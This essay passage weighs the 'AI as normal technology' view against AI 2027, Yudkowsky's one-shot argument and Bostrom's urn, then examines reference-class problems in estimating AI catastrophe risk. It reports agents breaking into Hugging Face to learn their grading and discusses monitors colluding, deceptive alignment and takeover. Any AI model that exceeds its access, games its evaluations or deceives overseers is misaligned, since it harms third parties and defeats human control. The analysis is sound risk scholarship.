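Diffusion can be slow without anyone intending it, but people have to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, on which they agree with the critics who joined them in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still prefer resilience to restricting access to powerful models, because they think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

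### Revisions after the Hugging Face break-in

Proponents of this view had also argued that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This happened during testing, before slow adoption could protect anyone.

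In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

The concession about precautions weakens their case about markets too. They believe known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, so by their account a leading company had the means to prevent it and did not use them. Another company suffered the harm. This resembles the market failure they described in steamboats and meatpacking before regulators stepped in, and they propose a similar remedy, which is to make AI companies legally liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, because known methods may not be enough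 for more capable agents.

People who hold this view think another part of it has held up. The agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that failures will appear early, while they are small enough to correct, but it is weaker than it looks because people can learn only of the incidents that agents failed to hide.

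In November 2026 the pair and a colleague announced a research organization called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defense against risk and say it must become central. They also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The team intends to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

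## The view that advanced AI removes those causes

Recursive self-improvement is also central to the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Earlier that year, the forecasting group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. The group expected this self-improvement to start within two to ten years. Its reply argues that the slow diffusion and human control on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely will not constrain AI, and that people may get only one chance to handle the biggest risk.

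### The boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where most predictive tools still use decades-old statistics. The group replies that these fields are some of the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its own systems and train its doctors. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan with ChatGPT can just type it in, and the hospital may never know. The group thinks AI spreads this way because a language model is general and humanlike enough to fit into existing work. A lawyer, for example, might consult one much as they would a paralegal.

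The group also doubts that AI must earn people's trust by doing well at minor tasks before they rely on it. In 2025 the social media site X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterward. This is a fair counterexample, though Grok had little power to do harm by answering questions on a website.

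Most bold adopters could not cause a global catastrophe, so the group's argument depends mainly on three with more influence: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so they don't have to wait for anyone. If those models speed up research, the companies get better models, which they can use at once, and slow adoption by hospitals does not slow this loop. The group also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor left out the military. It thinks that military competition drives arms races, and that governments that depend on civilian companies for military AI will hesitate to restrain those companies.

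Narayanan and Kapoor cited self-driving cars, which took two decades to improve, as evidence that safety limits how fast AI can learn in the real world. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours. It infers that the cars improved slowly because they needed far more data than people do, which developers may be able to change. A commenter who teaches adults to ride motorcycles was not convinced, because learners turn the handlebars the "wrong" way to take a corner without being taught to or noticing that they do it. Evolution may therefore have supplied much of the skill in advance, in which case a machine would have to learn more than a teenager does in those hours at the wheel.

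The group's argument is weaker for obstacles outside the AI companies. It says that companies could use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to overcome these bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that greater capability can overcome such bottlenecks. Describing what superintelligence could do also gives doubters no reason to believe that self-improvement leads to it. The claim that AI companies can adopt their own systems immediately is stronger, because outsiders can check it now. It means that slow diffusion offers little protection inside those companies, but leaves open how much they could achieve before they needed factories, clinical trials or anyone's permission.

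The group also argues that people should act on a plausible mechanism before it has played out. In March 2020 Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its exponential spread, while "base-raters" trusted the rule that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong, and their reasoning was much like that of people who expect AI to be safe because past technologies were. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as safety. The growthers also had a kind of evidence that forecasters of an intelligence explosion lack, because they could measure how fast the virus was spreading and knew that earlier viruses had caused pandemics.

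### Controlling a possible enemy

The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing, monitoring and similar controls will help while AI is close to human ability. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It expects such controls to fail later, because they come from ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders can assume that their own tools, such as spam filters, are not secretly helping the attackers.

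To explain the difference, the group borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects against everyone except Mossad. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also check their own people's loyalty. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to ask whether any of its employees are Russian spies. For AI, the counterpart of loyalty is alignment, which means training a system to act in line with its developers' values and expectations.

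The comparison raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to use some AI systems to detect deception in others. If the monitoring and monitored systems are both misaligned, they might cooperate against their overseers. In the worst ending of the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to counter each other make a deal instead. The scenario is fictional, and the Mossad comparison applies only if AI systems become much more capable than their overseers.

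Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they will in most fields, because people can use AI tools too. The group sees no reason why progress should stop near today's best human performance. In forecasting, for example, professional pundits might have seemed the upper limit in 1980, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found that teams of them did better still. One commenter replied that such gains tend to shrink over time, and that Einstein was not exponentially smarter than Newton. The apparent limit in forecasting was too low several times, but that doesn't show that the real limit is high enough for AI to defeat human control.

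### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Yudkowsky gave one of the main reasons in an earlier TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He argued that people overcame other challenges by making mistakes and trying again, but that if they get superhuman AI wrong, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

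Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the passage of the book that sets out the argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Before a certain point, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals.
2. After that point, it would succeed if it tried.
3. Developers can test their safety methods only before that point, because nobody would survive a failed test afterward.
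4. Therefore the methods must work the first time anyone uses them on a system that powerful.

If this is right, the ability to correct failures no longer protects anyone, because people can correct a failure only if they survive it. Even a failure that killed nobody might be permanent if the system could stop people from changing it.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate the problem ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could fix errors by updating its software by radio from Earth. In 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which permanently cut off contact and left the engineers no way to fix the error.

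NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth. According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same comparison and describes superintelligence as even harder to get right than the most difficult space missions.

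Developers can't safely reproduce a situation in which an AI system has enough power to win. Yudkowsky compares testing a system without that power to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A dishonest person might return the ten dollars because it was too little to steal. Likewise, a deceptively aligned AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to win.

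### Gradual progress as a reply

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can notice and correct problems. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it.

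They also complain that the book relies on parables and makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence from existing AI, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. The lack of testable predictions is a serious weakness in a book so confident of its conclusion. They also think the incidents cited in the book's online appendix, such as blackmail in experiments, look more human than alien. But humanlike motives would not make a powerful system safe, since people also blackmail and resist being stopped.

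Gradual progress resolves less of the problem than Barnett and colleagues suppose. Even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that could succeed in taking over. A comment on the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a gap between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Even with continuous progress, people would still need to apply lessons from the first kind of failure to prevent the second.

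Much of the discussion under Yudkowsky's post concerned how well such lessons would carry over. The AI researcher Sam Marks suggested that each level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can reduce it. If the probability at level i is p_i, given that people have survived the earlier levels, the chance of getting through k levels is

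(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_k).

With ten levels and a 2 percent risk at each, the total risk is about 18 percent. Dividing progress into smaller steps therefore helps only if it makes the steps safer, for example because people learn enough at one level to reduce the risk at the next. Marks expects that they can reduce it substantially, depending on how long they have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Yudkowsky grants that people will learn something from weaker systems but expects it to be far too little, and the loss of two space probes cannot settle whether he or Marks is right.

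Having only one attempt also makes failure worse without making it more likely. The first attempt at a crewed Moon landing succeeded. In its review of the book, Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Someone who accepts that there will be no second attempt could still expect the first to go well, depending on how they answer these questions.

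### Luck as an explanation

Narayanan and Kapoor think the causes of past safety will persist, and their critics think advanced AI will remove them. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), instead attributes the safety record to luck rather than care or wisdom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

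Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments, but someone would have worked out the secret or leaked it, and governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance. Before Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that bombs would be hard to make.

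Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless three present conditions change enough: states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

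We can learn little about such an urn from a clean record. Suppose one ball in a hundred is black and each draw is independent. The chance of drawing a hundred balls without a black one is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. Alexander's count of a hundred major inventions without a disaster would then be unsurprising, yet the next hundred draws would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one black ball. The record is strong evidence only against much higher rates, such as one in ten.

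However, the luck in Bostrom's example has a permanent cause. Plutonium will remain hard to make, but that protects people only from nuclear weapons. If each dangerous technology happened to have its own obstacle, the safety record would resemble Norton's samples of wax, which share a name but not the composition that determines the melting point. Each past case of safety would have a cause, but none of those causes would be a reason to expect an obstacle in the next case.

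Bostrom gives too little credit to human caution. He himself says treaties and nonproliferation efforts are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. It was lucky that fissile material is hard to make, but governments still had to use that difficulty to restrict access. His hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because no number of safe inventions can show that the urn contains no black ball. His easy bomb, a thought experiment, shows that a black ball is conceivable and that people would cope badly with one, but not that one exists or that AI would be one.

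### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025 members of both camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November the principal writers of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint essay in Asterisk. It defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that match or surpass top humans at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working autonomously and coordinating with one another. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

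They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, people will move to others, and the remaining tasks will limit the overall gain. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. This is a large concession, but a technology can be abnormal without being catastrophic, and they did not agree that strong AGI would cause a catastrophe.

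Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the three *AI 2027* writers about whether companies can develop strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it will require feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The *AI 2027* writers expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also think that controls will fail against strong AGI unless developers have solved alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in controls other than alignment. Neither group thinks that alignment has been solved or that today's AI systems should control critical infrastructure.

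One of their shared forecasts has already failed. They thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But AI can produce a mathematical proof without feedback from hospitals, markets or roads, so this result hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about how companies would have to develop strong AGI.

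Their definition also requires AI to equal top humans at nearly everything, which advanced AI need not do. The joint essay describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't operate autonomously for long, though the *AI 2027* writers add in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier. Eight months later, agents that fell well short of strong AGI broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

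## Which past cases belong in the count

Much of the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology is about what advanced AI resembles. Anyone who argues from a count of past technologies has to decide this first, because it determines the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate how often catastrophe occurs. Advanced AI is an invention, a technology with uses across the economy, a possible weapon and a system that makes its own plans. Each description groups it with different past cases, which give different probabilities of catastrophe.

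### The consumptive Englishman

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite answers to whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there. A figure for English people with tuberculosis would help, but perhaps nobody has collected one, and Smith's age, occupation and family history put him in even narrower classes.

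Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century German philosopher, thought that probabilities were long-run frequencies, so he had to say which series of cases a frequency came from. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories also have this problem, though other philosophers often treated it as a problem only for Reichenbach's. If a probability is the physical tendency of a setup to produce an outcome, someone has to describe the setup, and different descriptions give different tendencies. If a probability is a person's degree of belief, a theory avoids the problem only if it allows any consistent set of beliefs, and then it gives no reason to prefer 1 percent to 50 percent. Once the theory requires beliefs to match known frequencies, the believer has to choose which frequencies to match.

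Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and neither is the single correct one. This removes a philosophical puzzle, but Smith's doctor still has to decide which facts to take into account. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly holds that, whatever we take probability to be, the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. A forecaster who calls a 1 percent risk from AI a personal judgment therefore still has to explain what that judgment is based on.

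### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. To apply it here, suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a global catastrophe, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n technologies without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is

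∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The answer is the same as if we added two imaginary cases to the record, one catastrophic and one safe, and took the frequency.

The table applies the rule to four reference classes. The figure of ten thousand inventions is a round number. The 24 general-purpose technologies are those listed in *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and that makes many further inventions possible. The weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological. The last column replaces Laplace's assumption with a different starting point, explained below.

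| Reference class | Past cases (n) | Laplace's rule | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 3.8% | 0.098% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3 | 20% | 0.0997% |
| Earlier technologies that make and pursue their own plans | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

Under Laplace's rule, the highest estimate is about five thousand times the lowest, even though all four estimates use the same history. One could also dispute that the empty class is empty, because domesticated animals, which are on the list of 24, pursue goals of their own, and someone might count corporations as a technology that makes plans.

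None of these percentages deserves much trust. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, warned that counting cases works only if they are equally possible, and called judging this "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". Few people would think a plough is as likely as a warhead to cause a catastrophe. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rule usually exaggerates the chance of an unprecedented event because it gives the event a 50 percent chance in the first case.

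The post recommends starting with a lower probability. If the first case has a chance of 1 in 1,000, a standard version of the calculation gives 1/(n + 1,000) after n safe cases. The estimates are much closer together, but those in the last three rows depend almost entirely on the starting figure, which 24 safe technologies barely change. The post suggests taking that figure from common sense or from empirical reference classes, so the original problem returns when choosing the starting figure.

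### Is electricity one technology or hundreds?

*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn of inventions, which requires deciding what counts as one ball. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, count electricity as a single technology, defined as the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electric current. They include the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and transmission lines, none of which was the critical invention alone. Someone else could count those five separately, or add the refrigerator and the toaster.

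They also accept that membership in their category is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but not at any particular moment. Some scholars recognize only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, namely steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information technology. If only those three count as general-purpose technologies, Laplace's rule gives 20 percent instead of 4 percent.

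In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the list includes the wheel and the engine but not the ball bearing, the pulley or the lever, and whether factory production is a technique at all. He thought such disputes were inevitable and that the definitions mattered less than how they were used. That is reasonable for a theory of economic growth, but Laplace's rule gives a different answer whenever an item is added or removed. The list also omits nuclear weapons, because it was compiled to cover technologies that transform economies, but a count of dangerous technologies would surely include them.

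In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to build a more relevant list, limited to inventions for which he could construct a story about how they might risk something like human extinction, a narrower outcome than global catastrophe. His formula, 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of cases counted, assumes that very high and very low chances are likelier than middling ones. Counting categories of threatening inventions gave an extinction risk of about 5 percent over fifty years, while counting individual inventions gave about 0.6 percent. These results correspond to roughly nine categories and 81 inventions. Nine cases without extinction are very weak evidence of safety. If each category had a 40 percent chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1 percent chance of surviving all nine.

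Splitting technologies into smaller ones seems an easy way to make AI look safer. Suppose we divide each of the 24 general-purpose technologies into 100 inventions. Laplace's rule then gives the next invention a risk of only 0.04 percent. But if we treat AI the same way, it too consists of about 100 inventions, and we need the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. After n safe cases, the rule gives the next m cases a combined risk of

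m/(n + m + 1).

With n = 2,400 and m = 100, this is 4.0 percent, almost the same as the 3.8 percent for undivided technologies. The low figure came from dividing past technologies into parts while counting AI as a single unit. Someone who cites ten thousand inventions and gets a risk of 0.01 percent is therefore assuming that advanced AI is about as large a step as a typical invention on the list.

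### What counts as a safe outcome

People who agree on which cases to count may still disagree about their outcomes. The 24 general-purpose technologies include the three-masted sailing ship, which carried Europeans and their diseases to the Americas. Estimates of the deaths that followed vary widely, but some reach about a tenth of the world's population, which is the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold for a global catastrophe. After s catastrophes in n cases, Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next case will be a catastrophe as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting the ship as the only catastrophe among the 24, rather than counting none, raises the estimate from about 4 percent to about 8 percent.

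Most people would blame the deaths on smallpox and other diseases, made worse by war, forced labor and hunger, and would see the ship only as the way the diseases arrived. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, notes that many past disasters had several causes, and that the worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine. He also argues that technology by itself cannot raise the risk of catastrophe far above its historical rate, since none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe as he defines it. That argument needs a rule for dividing blame among causes. A rule that holds a technology responsible only when it kills directly would also excuse an AI system that persuaded people to start a war.

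Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels are harder to score because their histories are unfinished. Counting them as safe treats survival so far as the final result, yet chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants looked safe for more than forty years before chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Leaving out unfinished cases is no better, because it would empty the class of weapons of mass destruction, all three kinds of which still exist, and raise the estimate from 20 to 50 percent. It would also remove most of the 24 general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues note that the three-masted ship has almost disappeared, but electricity still makes new inventions possible.

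Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They record how long each patient has survived so far, which uses the evidence without pretending to know the outcome. We could likewise count years of exposure to a technology. Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, address a difficulty with this approach, which is that the ordinary rule gives different answers depending on whether one counts in days or years. If we divide time into ever shorter periods, the formula for several future cases approaches

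t/(T + t),

where T is the number of years without a catastrophe and t is the number of years ahead. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so this gives an 11 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe in the next ten years and a 50 percent chance in the next 81. These are alarming numbers for something that the simpler count records as one safe technology.

The calculation assumes that each year is equally dangerous, which is doubtful in both cases. The danger from nuclear weapons changes with politics, and the harm from fossil fuels grows as carbon dioxide accumulates. Anyone who corrects for this has to explain why some years are more dangerous than others, which they can't do by counting years.

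### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's own remedy was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. Similarly, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe how an insurer might start with drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age and type of car. They suggest that the estimated risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurance company.

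Insurers make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem in such conditions, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. The first advanced AI is an individual case, and good predictions about thousands of others cannot offset a mistake about it.

Reichenbach's two requirements also conflict. As we narrow the class from inventions to general-purpose technologies and then to technologies that make their own plans, it fits advanced AI better, but we run out of cases. Today's AI systems are a narrow class that does have cases. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate extinction risk from their recorded accidents, but found too few deadly incidents to support the extrapolation and called the result uninformative. More incidents might not have helped much, because a robot injuring a worker is weak evidence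 about a system that could resist its operators.

We therefore have to use a broader class, and Reichenbach's advice does not settle which one. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who considers reference classes useful even for unusual political events. A forecaster judging whether Greece would leave the euro, for example, could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful reference class for an AI catastrophe and think the analyst can only choose one by intuition. They direct this criticism at people who want governments to act on estimates of extinction risk, but it applies equally to someone who counts past inventions and concludes that the risk is negligible.

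### Classes that no relevant factor divides

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a better test of when to stop narrowing. In his account, which Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, sets out, a suitable class is homogeneous, meaning that no further fact about its members changes the probability of the outcome. If A is the class and B the outcome, then for every relevant way C of dividing the class,

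P(B | A and C) = P(B | A).

Salmon wanted the broadest class that passes this test, to avoid wasting data on irrelevant distinctions. Papineau (1985), discussing recovery from an illness, says we can ignore hair color because it makes no difference to a patient's chances. We must account for any factor that does make a difference.

By this standard, someone who counts all technologies together must show that a technology's ability to make its own plans does not affect its chance of causing a catastrophe. They cannot show this from the safety record, because it contains no catastrophes. Whether we divide the record by century, size or machine color, the frequency is zero in every group, so human control looks as irrelevant as color. The same test would have suggested that region does not affect a swan's color, since European swans were white in every region and season, yet Australia has black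 swans. The record also contains no technologies that make their own plans, which is the group that matters most.

With ordinary data, statistics can better separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but among days with the same air pressure, a storm is equally likely whatever the barometer reads. Papineau (1978) asks why we stop regarding one event as the cause of another when their association disappears in this way, and discusses Salmon's attempt to define causes by such statistical relations. Investigators can test barometers like this because they have records of both stormy and calm days, but nobody has a comparable set of technologies that did and did not cause a global catastrophe.

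To judge which differences matter, we therefore have to ask what prevents catastrophes. If human control kept past technologies safe, a class that mixes supervised machines with autonomous ones is not homogeneous. If past technologies were safe because none was powerful enough to destroy civilization, we should divide them by power instead, and a weak autonomous machine belongs in the same class as a plough. Under Salmon's test, we need at least a rough theory of why technologies were safe even to decide what to count. The theory can be incomplete, since we can tell that paint had little to do with the safety of steam engines without knowing exactly how they became safe.

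Salmon's views changed in a similar way, from a statistical model of explanation to one based on causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* covers both. Laplace had also seen the limits of counting. He calculated that after five thousand years of recorded sunrises, the odds of another were about 1.8 million to one, but added that they were incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

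### Averaging over several classes

A forecaster who cannot choose one reference class might use several and average the results. Freitas-Groff did this for extinction from superhuman AI, drawing on known extinction threats, past inventions, product defects, AI accidents and the effects of intelligent species on other animals. The estimates for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

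Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the effects of intelligent species, but he still had to choose which species to count. About half of all species of very large animals (megafauna) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, this suggests a 50 percent risk. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knew, the other seven had caused no extinctions. Averaging over all eight gives about 6 percent, and averaging over some 450 primate species gives about 0.1 percent.

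The type of average also mattered. With the same reference classes and weights, the weighted arithmetic mean of his estimates over fifty years was about 3.8 percent, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of about 0.03 percent. A geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root, so a few tiny estimates can pull it far down. A forecaster could weight each class by how closely it resembles advanced AI in the respects that affect safety, but this again requires knowing what those respects are.

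Freitas-Groff offers his numbers as a starting point for discussion and expects people to adjust them. He cites research suggesting that good forecasters usually begin with a base rate, and argues that comparing reference classes at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. This helps someone who expects AI to resemble the printing press and someone who expects it to resemble a new species identify the comparison they disagree about.

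## When a known cause licenses extrapolation

Forecasters need at least a rough theory of why past technologies were safe before they can choose a reference class. According to Norton's material theory of induction, every other good induction also depends on background knowledge. He calls the fact that makes an induction reasonable, or "licenses" it, the material postulate.

### Why no universal rule works

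In his 2003 article, Norton argues that no rule of induction can both apply to every subject and reliably give good results. The rule "some A's are B, therefore all A's are B" applies to everything and often fails. Limiting it to uniform A's doesn't help unless we can cite facts about particular materials, such as bismuth or wax, because otherwise "uniform" can only mean "suitable for this rule". Mill tried to base induction on the principle that the course of nature is uniform. Norton replies that nature is uniform only in certain respects, and that specifying them means stating particular facts or laws.

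He finds the same problem in subtler rules, such as choosing the simplest curve that fits the data. A biologist studying growth would choose an exponential curve over a fifth-degree polynomial that fits equally well, even though the exponential corresponds to a polynomial with infinitely many terms. The biologist knows that exponentials appear in the laws of growth, and this knowledge determines which curve seems simple. *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* (Reiss, 2019) quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1966 remark that if scientists had a mechanical procedure for induction, they would hardly still be looking for the cause of cancer.

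A good material postulate can make a very small sample sufficient. Norton (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, describes how Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallizations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. From specks of radium chloride, she reported the form of its crystals as a general fact, and Ernest Rutherford soon repeated the claim. They could generalize from so little because chemists had learned, from work that René Just Haüy began in the late eighteenth century, that each crystalline substance has its own characteristic form. If that principle had no exceptions, one good sample would be conclusive. Some substances can crystallize in more than one form, so a more accurate version of the principle makes the conclusion only highly probable.

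Norton also considers whether probability theory could replace such principles. If we treat the samples as independent, each with a probability s of having the expected form, then after n successes the probability for the next sample is still s. The hypothesis that all samples have this form has a prior probability of at most s to the power n, which is about 0.003 percent if s is 0.9 and n is 100. If we instead let each success raise the probability of the next, we have assumed a connection between the samples before looking at them. The calculation doesn't determine which connections to assume, since, as Norton points out, it would work just as well for the hypothesis that all radium chloride is in Paris.

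Laplace's rule depends on an assumption of this kind. We can use it to turn a safety record into a probability only if we assume from the start that the safety of technologies as different as ploughs and warheads is connected.

### A material postulate for technology

To apply Norton's theory to the safety record, we need a fact that justifies expecting the next technology to be like the earlier ones. "All technologies are safe" would justify this, but it already contains the conclusion. "Societies adapt to new technologies" has the same defect as Mill's principle that nature is uniform, because societies adapt to some technologies better than others and we can't tell from the statement which ones.

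Narrower facts are more useful. For example, aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft when several crash for the same unexplained reason. This helps the case that AI will be safe because it is a fact about people and institutions rather than machines, and regulators will still exist when advanced AI arrives. But it supports conclusions only about hazards that, like air crashes, people notice and can end by no longer using the technology.

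Norton thinks that finding the material postulate lets people reduce the risk of error. They can look for more evidence about a particular fact they doubt, but they have no obvious way to check a general rule of induction. People who noticed that the tides followed the moon could only guess that the moon caused them, until Newton's theory of gravity gave much better grounds for thinking so. Similarly, a person who doubts that regulators could ground an AI system can investigate who would have the authority to do it and whether they could find every copy.

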